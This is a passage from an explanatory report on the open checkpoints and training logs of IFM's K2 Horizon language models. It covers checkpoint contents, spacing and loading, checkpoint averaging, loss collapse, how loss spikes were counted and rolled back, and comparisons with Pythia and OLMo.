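IFM has published 380 checkpoints, between 36 and 70 for each model. They probably lack some of the information needed to resume the original runs exactly, and they are too far apart to show brief events in training.

### What a checkpoint contains

Testing a model requires only its parameters and a few small files that describe its architecture and vocabulary. Resuming a training run exactly also requires the run's position in the data and the optimizer state, which is the information from recent steps that the training algorithm uses to adjust the parameters.

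K2 Horizon's optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every parameter. One is of the recent gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in that parameter, and the other is of their squares. Apart from some corrections, each step changes the parameter by

−(learning rate) × (average gradient) / √(average squared gradient)

A parameter moves by about the learning rate at each step if its gradients keep the same sign, but hardly moves if they keep changing sign.

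*K2-Horizon* reports that the K2 Team saved the optimizer state on its own cluster, but IFM has probably not published it. The flagship's final weights take up 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter. During training, the team stored each parameter in four bytes, and AdamW's two averages normally take another four bytes each, so a complete training checkpoint would be about 4.6 terabytes. On its September model cards for the 7B and the 0.9B, IFM explained how to find particular checkpoints but did not mention the optimizer state or the data position. The main download of K2 Horizon's predecessor, *K2-V2*, has no optimizer file either.

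This hardly matters for most experiments, because old gradients soon have little effect on AdamW's two running averages. At the K2 Team's settings, a gradient's weight in them shrinks by 10 and 5 percent per step, so after 100 steps even the slower average retains only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent, of its starting value. A researcher can begin with empty averages, raise the learning rate gradually from near zero, and soon have usable ones. The K2 Team did the same between the flagship's two pre-training phases, discarding the optimizer state and raising the learning rate again over 1,000 steps.

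Replaying part of the original run, for example to check whether a loss spike recurs at the same step, requires the original optimizer state and the original batches in their original order. The published datasets do not record that order.

### Loading a checkpoint

IFM stores the checkpoints of each model on Hugging Face as revisions, which are labelled versions of the same set of files. This Python code lists the labels for the 7B and then loads the model from the end of pre-training:

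```python
from huggingface_hub import list_repo_refs
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

refs = list_repo_refs("IFM/K2-Horizon-7B")
print([r.name for r in refs.branches + refs.tags])

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "IFM/K2-Horizon-7B",
    revision="base_final",
    trust_remote_code=True,
)
```

Without the `revision` argument, the code loads `main`, the finished model. Listing the labels first is useful because IFM's naming varies. On the 7B's card, the ends of the mid-training stages have labels of the form `mid_*_final`. For the 0.9B, IFM used `mid1_75k` and `mid2_47k`, which include the approximate step. The labels for *K2-V2* were more systematic, with the stage and the full step number, as in `base_0720000`. The flagship's step counter went back to zero after the first 210,000 steps, so "step 100,000" could refer to either phase of pre-training.

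IFM advises users who need reproducible results to specify a revision, because developers can replace the files under `main`. Developers can also move a label to a different version, so the safest revision to specify is the 40-character identifier that Hugging Face assigns to each version. Recording this identifier matters most for the 32B, whose unfinished September weights were in effect an intermediate checkpoint.

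### Number, spacing and storage

The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, but later deleted most of them and kept "milestones", usually one every 5,000 steps. A run of 1.1 million steps produced about 4,400 checkpoints and 220 milestones, of which at most 70 are public.

| Model | Saves in pre-training | Milestones in pre-training | Published checkpoints, all stages | Smallest possible average gap in pre-training (billions of tokens) | Storage for all published checkpoints (terabytes) |
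|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 2,400 | 120 | 36 | 140 | 0.08 |
| 3.7B | 4,400 | 220 | 68 | 322 | 0.7 |
| 7B | 4,400 | 220 | 70 | 313 | 1.3 |
| 32B | 4,400 | 220 | 69 | 318 | 4.8 |
| 36B-A4B | 4,400 | 220 | 69 | 318 | 5.2 |
| 375B-A23B | 1,800 | 90 | 68 | 222 | 52 |

The gaps in the table were calculated as if every published checkpoint came from pre-training. The real gaps must be larger, because the K2 Team's inventory covers every training stage. The inventory shows the checkpoints as ticks in training order but gives only a total for each model, so readers have to use the ticks or the list of labels to count the checkpoints per stage. The 32B and 36B-A4B have no reinforcement learning checkpoints because they were not trained with reinforcement learning.

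At one milestone per 5,000 steps, the 7B's four mid-training stages had 19 milestones. If IFM published all 19, at most 51 checkpoints would remain for pre-training and post-training. By a rough calculation, the average gap between pre-training checkpoints would then be at least 21,500 steps, or about 430 billion tokens.

The storage figures may be too low because they assume that each checkpoint is as large as the final weights. K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters, and its main download, the checkpoint from the end of mid-training, takes up 290 gigabytes, or four bytes per parameter. If IFM stored K2 Horizon's intermediate checkpoints the same way, the full set for the flagship would take up 103 terabytes instead of 52.

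Researchers can download one checkpoint, run their tests and delete it before fetching the next, so they don't need to store them all at once. The whole 7B series would take about three hours to download on a one-gigabit connection, and each checkpoint fits on a single good graphics card. The flagship's series would take nearly five days, and running even one of its checkpoints at full precision requires something like the eight-H200 server IFM used to test the finished model.

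Storage may explain why IFM did not publish more checkpoints of the flagship, but it does not explain the small models well. All 220 pre-training milestones of the 7B would take up about four terabytes, less than six checkpoints of the flagship. The K2 Team also copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage during training. If the team still has them, IFM could triple the number of published 7B checkpoints at little cost.

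### What the spacing can and cannot show

The published checkpoints are well suited to studying gradual changes. A researcher could follow a benchmark score over pre-training, check whether an ability first appeared before or during mid-training, or measure how the model's internal representations changed. If the 7B learned to solve a type of problem during pre-training, a researcher could typically use the checkpoints to locate the change to within a few hundred billion tokens, or about 2 percent of the run.

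Researchers can also use the intermediate checkpoints to compare the order in which two models learn things. The 3.7B and 36B-A4B models trained on the same batches at every step, so their checkpoints from the same step had exactly the same training text. For this comparison, both series must have checkpoints labeled with the same steps.

Events that last a few steps will almost always fall between two checkpoints. Half of the loss spikes in the first phase of the flagship's pre-training lasted four steps or fewer, while its published checkpoints are on average at least 6,600 steps apart. Researchers can see these spikes in the training logs, but they cannot examine the model's parameters during one. They also cannot isolate the effect of a single document, because the 7B trains on hundreds of millions of documents between one checkpoint and the next.

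The inventory also doesn't list a separate set of checkpoints from discarded branches, the stretches of training that the K2 Team abandoned when it went back to an earlier checkpoint. Many of the flagship's worst moments occurred in these branches. IFM's predecessors handled this better for K2-65B, which had two major loss spikes. LLM360 published the checkpoints from both spikes, about 34 from one and 8 from the other, and paired each with the normal checkpoint from the same point in the run so that anyone can compare them.

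Results from a single checkpoint can also be misleading. During mid-training of the 3.7B model, the MMLU-Pro score dropped by about 28 points at one checkpoint and had fully recovered by the next one the team tested. A surprising result is worth checking against neighbouring checkpoints before anyone draws conclusions from it.

### Constant learning rates and averaged checkpoints

In many training runs, the learning rate falls steadily after a short warm-up. Each batch pulls the parameters in a slightly different direction, so they jump around when the rate is high and settle as it falls. A late checkpoint from such a run has been trained on more text than an early one and has had more chance to settle, and some of the improvement near the end comes from settling alone.

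After the warm-up, five of the K2 Horizon models stayed at their peak learning rate for the rest of pre-training, so a difference between two checkpoints of the same model reflects additional training and not a change in the rate. This makes K2 Horizon unusually good for studying what a model gains from more data. The exception is the 0.9B, whose rate fell to a tenth of its peak. For the flagship, comparisons are best made within one phase, because the data mix changed between its two phases.

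None of these checkpoints has settled, so each probably performs somewhat worse than the model could have at that point in training. Comparing one with another developer's finished base model would be unfair to K2 Horizon.

The K2 Team dealt with this at the end of pre-training by averaging several checkpoints, parameter by parameter. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, explained why this works. Suppose four equally spaced checkpoints are θ₁ to θ₄, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the changes from each to the next. Then θ₂ is θ₁ + u₁, θ₃ is θ₁ + u₁ + u₂, and so on, and the average of all four is

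θ₁ + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃

The average includes three quarters of the oldest change but only a quarter of the newest, which approximates a linear decay of the learning rate. The two are not identical because a model trained with a lower learning rate would have reached different parameters and so had different gradients.

In their main experiment, Tian and colleagues started with a mixture-of-experts model with 16.3 billion parameters that had already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens, and trained two copies of it on 400 billion more. They lowered the learning rate during training for one copy, and kept it constant for the other and averaged that copy's checkpoints. The best averaged model scored 64.0 across the benchmarks, and the best model with the falling rate scored 62.7. The amount of training the average covered mattered more than the number of checkpoints in it.

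| Models | Checkpoints averaged | Steps between them | Training covered (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7B, 7B | 4 | 4,000 | 239 |
| 32B, 36B-A4B | 6 | 5,000 | 498 |
| 375B-A23B | 4 | 1,500 | 151 |

Outsiders might want to average checkpoints from earlier in training, for example to see how good a settled 7B would have been halfway through pre-training. The published checkpoints are generally too sparse for that. The team averaged the 7B over 239 billion tokens, but the public checkpoints are at least 313 billion tokens apart on average, so a 239-billion-token window would usually contain one or none. A researcher could average over a longer period, which would include more outdated parameters, or continue training from one checkpoint with a falling learning rate, which takes more compute.

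Comparing checkpoints from before and after the end of pre-training requires more care. Mid-training started from the averaged model, raised the learning rate back to its peak, and then lowered it to a tenth of the peak during the first stage. The data and context length changed at the same time. If a model does better after that stage than at the end of pre-training, readers cannot tell from the checkpoints alone which change was responsible. In each later stage, the learning rate stayed at the lower level after a brief warm-up, so it affects comparisons between those stages less.

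It is also unclear whether `base_final`, the 7B's label for the end of pre-training, refers to the last ordinary checkpoint or to the average, and IFM does not explain this on the model card. This matters to anyone who uses the checkpoint as the last point on a pre-training curve, because an averaged model would produce a jump unrelated to additional data. If the last four checkpoints are public, a researcher can find out by averaging them and comparing the result with `base_final`.

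### Comparison with Pythia and OLMo 3

The research group EleutherAI set the pattern for this kind of release in 2023 with Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, ten from the first 512 steps at doubling intervals, and one for every 1,000 steps after that. Each training run covered about 300 billion tokens, fewer than the 7B K2 Horizon model's training covers, on average, between one published checkpoint and the next.

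The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has used similarly close spacing in much larger runs. It published more than 500 checkpoints of its first models, at intervals of 1,000 steps, and tools for finding which data a model saw at each step, according to *OLMo* (2024). For the current generation, Ai2 promises all intermediate checkpoints in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B* gives a uniform naming scheme, such as `stage1-step10000`, and users load these checkpoints the same way as K2 Horizon's.

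| Model | Training tokens in main stage (trillions) | Typical gap between checkpoints (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 0.3 | 2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.9 | about 4 |
| K2-65B | 1.4 | about 10 |
| K2 Horizon 375B-A23B | 15.1 | at least 222 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 21.9 | at least 313 |

The figure for OLMo 3 assumes one checkpoint per 1,000 steps. This is consistent with *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), which used checkpoints from steps 1,411,000, 1,412,000 and 1,413,000, among others.

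Researchers rarely use a full series of checkpoints. That study used 27 of Pythia's checkpoints and 21 from the main stage of OLMo 3. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) used 30 of the 267 that Ai2 had published for an earlier OLMo model. K2 Horizon has enough checkpoints for studies of that size, so their number is not the main problem.

The positions of the checkpoints matter more. Models learn much of their basic grammar and vocabulary early, so the language-acquisition study concentrated on the beginning of training. Seventeen of its 27 Pythia checkpoints and six of its 21 OLMo 3 checkpoints come from the first 100 billion tokens. K2 Horizon's 7B had trained on about 100 billion tokens by its first regular milestone, at step 5,000. Unless IFM kept some earlier checkpoints, Pythia and OLMo 3 are much better for studying how a model first learns language. K2 Horizon is more useful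 for studying what happens after many trillions of tokens, a stage for which Pythia has no checkpoints.

Even Ai2's series is missing some post-training checkpoints. Because of a technical problem, *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* comes with only the last few from that stage. K2 Horizon's post-training checkpoints could be valuable because the flagship's five specialists branched off from the same mid-training checkpoint before the K2 Team merged them. A researcher studying what the merge preserved would need that shared checkpoint, all five specialists and the merged model, so it makes sense to look for those seven labels before planning the experiment.

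## What the logs and checkpoints show about training

Research on training dynamics examines how a model changes as it learns and why training sometimes goes wrong. Few developers of large models publish the records this research requires. IFM published the logs of 58 runs on Weights & Biases, a service for tracking experiments, and the K2 Team analysed the main runs in *K2-Horizon*. Outsiders can check many of the paper's findings against the logs.

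### Nearly identical loss curves

The 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models trained on the same corpus for 1.1 million steps. Larger models usually reach a lower loss, so the raw loss curves lie at different heights. To compare the curves' shapes, the K2 Team divided each model's loss by its median over the final 1 percent of steps and counted progress from the end of the 3,000-step warm-up. On this scale the four curves nearly coincide, which researchers call loss collapse.

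The division forces every curve to end near 1, so the agreement at the end is not evidence that the models trained similarly. The curves could still have differed earlier, for example if one model had made most of its progress in the first tenth of training while another improved steadily. The four models improved at a similar relative pace, but the division hides the differences in how good they became.

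The K2 Team links the result to the way it set the learning rate and weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, so the effect of each update gradually fades. The AdamW timescale τ measures how long this takes, as a fraction of the run:

τ = 1 / (η × λ × T)

Here η is the peak learning rate, λ the weight decay and T the number of steps. For the 7B, η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.06, so each step shrinks the parameters by a fraction ηλ = 0.000018 of their value. An update keeps about 37 percent of its direct effect after 1/0.000018, or about 55,600, steps, which is 5 percent of the run.

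The team made this timescale shorter for models with more training tokens per active parameter, in proportion to the inverse square root. The 7B had about 3,160 tokens per parameter. The square root is 56, and 0.05 × 56 is about 2.8. The other three models have similar products:

| Model | Peak learning rate | Tokens per active parameter | Timescale τ | τ × square root of tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
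| 3.7B | 0.0004 | 5,810 | 0.038 | 2.9 |
| 7B | 0.0003 | 3,160 | 0.051 | 2.8 |
| 32B | 0.00015 | 680 | 0.101 | 2.6 |
| 36B-A4B | 0.0004 | 4,700 | 0.038 | 2.6 |

For these four models, the timescale rule is equivalent to the learning-rate rule. The models all have the same weight decay, number of steps and number of tokens, so when the team lowered the learning rate with the square root of model size, that also determined the timescales.

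The theory behind this comes from *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that the curves of differently sized models coincide if the models have the same learning-rate schedule, tokens per parameter and timescale. The paper's own models, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, met these conditions, and their curves coincided. Meta's Llama 2 models differ in tokens per parameter and timescale, and their curves did not coincide.

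K2 Horizon meets only the condition about the schedule. Its four models differ more than eightfold in tokens per parameter and almost threefold in timescale. Experiments by Bergsma and colleagues suggest that, at a constant learning rate, more tokens per parameter and a shorter timescale both lower the normalized curve. The 3.7B's curve should therefore lie below the 32B's, but the K2 Team found them nearly on top of each other, so the result does not straightforwardly confirm the theory.

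One possible explanation is that the normalized curves have little room to differ in such long runs. The flagship was not part of this comparison, but it gives an idea of the scale. In its second phase, the loss was 1.01 at step 50,000 and averaged 0.98 at the end, 190,000 steps later, so for most of the run it was within about 3 percent of its final value.

A more sensitive method subtracts the irreducible loss, the part that no model could avoid, before dividing. If that were, say, 0.8, the same two points would give a ratio of 0.21/0.18, or 1.17. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) got its best agreement this way, whereas Bergsma and colleagues got theirs from plain division. The K2 Team graphs the agreement but does not quantify the remaining differences, and it did not train a model with deliberately mismatched settings to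 see whether its curve would differ. Outsiders can try both normalizations on the logs.

Loss collapse can help detect training faults early. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters, its departure from the shared curve revealed a numerical fault well before the raw loss visibly rose. Someone training a new model on IFM's corpus with a constant learning rate could use the K2 Horizon curves as a reference in the same way.

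Loss values can be compared only while the data mix stays the same. The flagship's average loss was 0.88 at the end of its first phase, 1.10 over the first 100 steps of its second, and still 0.98 after another eight trillion tokens. The second phase used a different mix, with more web text, so the higher loss is not evidence that the model got worse.

### How the K2 Team counted loss spikes

Loss varies from step to step because some batches are harder to predict than others. To separate spikes from this ordinary variation, the K2 Team gave the loss yₜ at each step t a score:

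zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 × MADₜ)

Here mₜ is the median loss over a window of preceding steps that covers 1 percent of the run. MADₜ is the median distance of the losses in that window from the running median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the variation follows a bell curve. Medians work better than averages here because one extreme value hardly changes them. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

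In one of the flagship's spikes, the loss rose from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. The spike's score was about 15, meaning the rise of 0.18 was about 15 times the typical fluctuation at that point, or about 0.012. Any loss above roughly 0.95 would have counted as a spike.

A much worse spike began at step 84,114. The loss climbed from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team went back to step 82,001 and trained through the same range again, this time without a spike. The rollback discarded about 2,500 steps, or 85 billion tokens of training.

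The K2 Team counted spikes both on the accepted trajectory, the chain of training segments that led to the final model, and on the branches it discarded:

| Run | Spikes on accepted trajectory | Spikes on discarded branches | Share of all spikes in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 453 |
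| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B-A4B | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

The flagship was the least stable model relative to its number of training steps. It needed 40 rollbacks over 450,000 steps, 35 of them after a spike. The 7B had the largest rollback, which discarded about 440 billion tokens of training, or 2 percent of its run.

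In the flagship's first phase, 69 percent of the loss spikes were on discarded branches, so the accepted trajectory alone makes training look much smoother than it was. The 184 discarded spikes include repeats, because the count went up each time the team resumed from the same checkpoint and the loss spiked again at the same place.

Most spikes were too short to trigger an automatic rollback. The flagship's monitor checked the log every half hour for ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2. Half of the accepted spikes in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer. The approach follows *K2-V2*, which let narrow spikes pass but rolled back wide ones because these had sometimes hurt benchmark scores.

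The monitor's fixed limits would have worked badly in the second phase, when the average loss was above 0.97 even at the end. Almost every window of ten steps would have met the first condition for a rollback, so a single step with a loss above 1.2 could have triggered one. The K2 Team notes that the limits need retuning when the loss level shifts.

### Spikes are hard to predict

A reliable warning would let a developer lower the learning rate or save a checkpoint before a spike. The gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, is an obvious candidate, and the logs record it at every step. The K2 Team modelled the chance that a spike would begin at a given step, allowing for the time since the last spike and the last restart. Only the gradient norm in the preceding ten steps helped predict one; values from 11 to 100 steps earlier added nothing measurable. When the norm in those ten steps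 was one standard deviation higher than usual (on a logarithmic scale), the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times in the second.

A rise in the gradient norm is too weak a warning of a spike to act on. The first phase had 267 spikes, including discarded ones, in more than 210,000 steps, so the chance of a spike at any given step was at most 0.13 percent. A gradient norm two standard deviations above normal would raise that chance to about 0.5 percent, so more than 99 percent of such alarms would be false. The K2 Team also points out that the rise may be the beginning of the spike itself.

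Spikes occurred even though the training program scaled the gradient down to a norm of 1 whenever it exceeded that. This scaling happened on about 1.5 percent of steps in the first phase and 0.5 percent in the second.

### The repeated failure near step 199,500

Near the end of the flagship's first phase, the loss rose twentyfold, to about 18, near step 199,555. Training restarted from the checkpoint saved at step 199,500, but the loss soon spiked again. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps.

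The team then rolled back further, to step 196,000. The run passed the steps where it had spiked before without a spike, and so did four later resumes from step 199,500. But new spikes appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, and got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000.

The K2 Team deliberately set no limit on how many times the monitor could return to the same checkpoint, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who could choose a better starting point.

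The episode is evidence that a bad batch of text is not enough to cause a spike. If the replays used the same batches, as seems likely, those batches caused trouble for the model from one checkpoint but not for a slightly different version of it, so the state of the parameters or the optimizer must also have mattered. Even training from the same checkpoint did not always fail, probably because the many chips in a large training run do not round and add numbers identically every time.

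Smaller experiments had similar results. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) skipped the batches that set off spikes and restored earlier optimizer states, but this only postponed the next spike. When they instead ignored the 0.2 percent of tokens with the highest loss, the visible spikes went away but the model learned less well. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), which describes models trained on chemical data, found spikes under several data orders and could not trace them to any particular item.

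K2-65B has a similar history. LLM360 restarted from checkpoint 160 after the first major spike, and training returned to normal, but a second spike began at checkpoint 186.

### Does a constant learning rate keep spikes coming?

In the six K2 Horizon runs with a constant learning rate, 43 to 67 percent of each run's spikes came in the first 40 percent of the run. If spikes were spread evenly, the share would be 40 percent. In the 0.9B's run, whose learning rate fell gradually, it was 91 percent. The K2 Team suggests that spikes continued so late in the other six runs because their learning rate was constant.

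The 7B model had about 50 spikes per 100,000 steps in the first 40 percent of its run and 44 afterwards, while the 0.9B model went from 25 to fewer than 2. The 0.9B's drop is too large for its spike rate to be proportional to its learning rate, which was still at about 69 percent of its peak at the 40 percent mark.

A threshold could explain this. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates the idea with a model that has only two parameters and the loss

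L = (w₁w₂ − 1)² / 2

The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, and these points form a curved valley. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂². If the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and the loss rises sharply. At the point (2, 0.5), the curvature is 4.25, so lowering the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the product from 2.1 to 1.7. This modest reduction is enough to stop the instability. Nobody knows whether spikes in large models work this way, and the paper lists their cause as an open problem.

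The comparison with the 0.9B is also a poor test, because that model differs from the others in size, vocabulary, batch size and amount of data. *K2-V2* describes a model closer in size to the 32B, with 70 billion parameters and a falling learning rate. The vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40 percent of training, compared with 52 percent of the 32B's spikes. But K2-V2 used different data, and its developers filtered out the discarded branches before counting. Its spikes were also most frequent in the first 20 percent of training, when the learning rate on a cosine schedule like the one it used would still have been above 90 percent of its peak, so some of the early instability probably had a cause other than the learning rate.

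Comparing the flagship's mid-training with its pre-training gives mixed evidence on whether a lower learning rate reduces spikes. In its last three mid-training stages, the model trained at a tenth of its peak learning rate and had ten spikes in 24,500 steps. That is about 41 per 100,000 steps, as many as on the accepted trajectory of the first pre-training phase. But all ten were marginal, with scores between 5.0 and 5.8, whereas the median spike in the first phase scored about 17. Seven of the ten came from a stage of 3,500 steps. If the team set the detector's window to 1 percent of that stage, the window covered 35 steps, too few for a good estimate of normal variation. The lower learning rate may well have prevented large spikes, although the data and the context length had also changed.

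Work on other models supports the idea that the learning rate contributes to spikes. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* reports that a much lower rate prevented spikes but slowed learning and led to a higher final loss. A developer might therefore reasonably accept some spikes in return for faster progress.

Another suspected cause of loss spikes is AdamW's running average of squared gradients, which can lag behind sudden changes. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), a model with 187 million parameters had fewer spikes when the average retained less of its old value at each step than the common 99.9 percent. K2 Horizon's setting retains only 95 percent, so this lag is less likely to be the main problem.

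Spikes persisted in the constant-rate runs, and the K2 Team's explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would continue two copies of the same 7B checkpoint on the same batches, one with a constant learning rate and one with a falling rate. The 7B had one accepted spike per 2,700 steps, so seeing about 50 in the constant-rate copy would take about 135,000 steps, an eighth of the original run. Starting with small models and raising their learning rates until they spike, as Chen and colleagues did, would take less compute.

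### Slow drift in the output layer

Chen and colleagues also studied a more dangerous failure, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates permanently. They traced it to the logits, the numbers a model computes for each possible next token and then converts to probabilities. AdamW can make all the logits drift in the same direction. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

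But computers store these numbers with limited precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values are less than 0.01 apart near 1 but 2 apart near 256. When the logits become large, rounding erases the small differences that determine the prediction. Chen and colleagues found that this rounding error grew rapidly before each failure. Using either higher precision or a simpler optimizer than AdamW for the output layer kept the runs stable.

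None of the K2 Horizon runs ended this way, but they are relevant because the problem gets worse with long training. Chen and colleagues saw it in models trained on about 240 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,160 for the K2 Horizon 7B. Weight decay delays the failure and their runs had none, so the 7B may have been safer than this comparison suggests.

Outsiders can measure the 7B's logits at successive checkpoints to find out whether the model was drifting. The wide spacing between checkpoints doesn't prevent this, because the change is gradual. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) has already tracked the output layers of several Pythia models and OLMo 2 7B over 32 checkpoints each.

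### Benchmark scores that fall and recover

Loss is not always a good guide to what a model can do at a particular moment. At step 20,000 of the 3.7B model's first mid-training stage, its scores fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro and about 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but its loss did not spike. By the next test, both scores had passed their earlier levels. The flagship had smaller drops of the same kind in its fourth mid-training stage, on MBPP (short Python tasks) and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks).

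The K2 Team does not explain the drops. The model may have temporarily changed how it formats its answers. The loss is an average over millions of tokens, whereas a benchmark score can depend on a few. A model that reasons correctly for 500 tokens gets no credit if it writes its choice in a form the scoring program does not recognise. A fault in the evaluation is also possible. A real loss of knowledge seems less likely, because the scores recovered so quickly.

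Someone with the checkpoint could distinguish these explanations fairly easily, most simply by rerunning the test and reading the answers. For multiple-choice questions, they could also compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, without having it write anything. If the right option still gets the highest probability, the problem was the format. The checkpoint from step 20,000 may be among those IFM published, since milestones were saved every 5,000 steps.

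*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) suggests that such changes may not show up in the loss. It found that a model's predictions and benchmark answers can change while its loss barely moves. In the main experiment, the researchers slightly altered the weights or AdamW's running averages at ten checkpoints of a small model, then continued training and measured how far each altered run moved from the original. Some checkpoints were much more sensitive than others. They followed one sensitive and one less sensitive checkpoint for up to 2,000 steps, and the altered run from the sensitive checkpoint moved further from its original at every point they measured.

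A high learning rate may contribute. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* compared mid-training checkpoints from Ai2 and found that the models' representations of meaning varied while the learning rate was high, then converged as it fell. This could apply to the 3.7B, whose rate was still about two thirds of its peak at step 20,000. A high rate does not explain the flagship's drops, which happened at a tenth of the peak rate.

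The score curves also jump between pre-training and mid-training. The K2 Team changed its evaluation procedure at that point, so the jump is not necessarily a real gain.

### Models trained on the same batches

The two pairs with identical pre-training batches, the 3.7B with the 36B-A4B and the 7B with the 32B, had these scores at the end of mid-training, before any differences in post-training:

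| Benchmark | 3.7B | 36B-A4B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.7 | 86.9 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.0 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| BBH | 84.4 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 87.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 88.2 | 92.1 | 87.6 | 92.2 |
| MBPP | 86.4 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.7 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 89.3 |

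The 7B and 32B are both dense, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of size. The 32B scored nearly ten points higher on GPQA Diamond, which tests science questions, but barely higher on MBPP and slightly lower on IFEval. The models also differ in number of layers (64 in the 32B, 36 in the 7B) and in learning rate. The different rates are reasonable because the best rate depends on model size, and a shared rate would have put one model at a disadvantage.

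The 3.7B and 36B-A4B share more settings, including the learning rate and layer width. The 36B-A4B uses only about a quarter more parameters per token but stores almost ten times as many in total, and it scored 5.4 points higher on average. Most of this gain probably comes from the extra stored parameters. But the 36B-A4B also has 12 more layers, Mixture-of-Value Attention and a different attention gate, which scales attention's output. The comparison cannot show how much each of these contributed.

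The K2 Team's main claim about its new architecture rests on a third comparison, between the 36B-A4B and the 32B. *K2-Horizon* says in one place that these models had identical settings, but its tables and training history contradict this. The models trained on the same corpus in different orders, and their peak learning rates were 0.0004 and 0.00015. At the end of pre-training, the sparse 36B-A4B trailed the 32B by 1.2 to 3.7 points on four benchmarks. By the end of mid-training, the average gap on the benchmarks in the table was 0.1 points.

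After fine-tuning, the dense model scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (62.6 to 58.6), and the sparse model scored higher on the banking test (26.8 to 24.1). These results are good evidence that a sparse model can match a dense one while using about a seventh of the parameters per token. They are weaker evidence for Mixture-of-Value Attention in particular, because a sparse model without it might have done as well. The team trained each model only once, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

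The pairs are especially useful for studying spikes because both models in a pair trained on the same batches. The 3.7B had 225 accepted spikes and the 36B-A4B had 30, so at least 195 of the 3.7B's spikes had no counterpart in the 36B-A4B. The 7B had 403 and the 32B had 100, so at least 303 of the 7B's spikes had no counterpart in the 32B. The text in a batch is evidently not enough to cause most spikes, though it could still contribute.

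*Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) found the same pattern elsewhere. When models trained on data in the same order, ordinary ups and downs in the loss repeated even with different starting parameters or small changes in architecture, but spikes did not.

The K2 Team reports how many spikes each model had but does not compare their timing within a pair of models. Outsiders can make this comparison with the logs. If spikes in the 3.7B and the 36B-A4B were unrelated, on average fewer than one of the 36B-A4B's 30 spikes should fall within 50 steps of a spike in the 3.7B. Even five such matches would suggest that some batches made spikes more likely in both models.

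Shared batches also make small differences in learning easier to see. A batch that is hard for both models raises both losses, and subtracting one loss curve from the other removes much of this common variation. A researcher could use the difference to look for periods when the sparse model learned faster than the dense one.

### Research on other open checkpoints

No outside study of training dynamics appears to have used K2 Horizon by early December 2026, about a month after the technical report came out. Researchers have mostly worked with Pythia and Ai2's OLMo models, whose checkpoints are older and much closer together.

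*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) shows why the spacing between checkpoints matters. It tested whether different models acquire abilities in a similar order, using checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360's first two models, Amber and Crystal. The researchers used about 20 checkpoints per model, all from within the first trillion tokens of training. The K2 Horizon 7B probably has no more than three or four public checkpoints in that range. The researchers chose Amber and Crystal to examine the effect of training data, since one trained mainly on ordinary text and the other on much more code.

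K2 Horizon suits studies that compare different models trained on the same data. It also covers the later stages of training, which researchers have begun to study in other models. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, for example, followed OLMo 3 beyond pre-training, using 12 checkpoints from its second stage and nine from its third.

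## What it would take to reproduce a model

On launch day, Xing told Reuters that researchers could use the release to reproduce IFM's results, as The Express Tribune reported. "Reproduce" could mean at least four things:

1. running a published model on the same tests and getting the same scores
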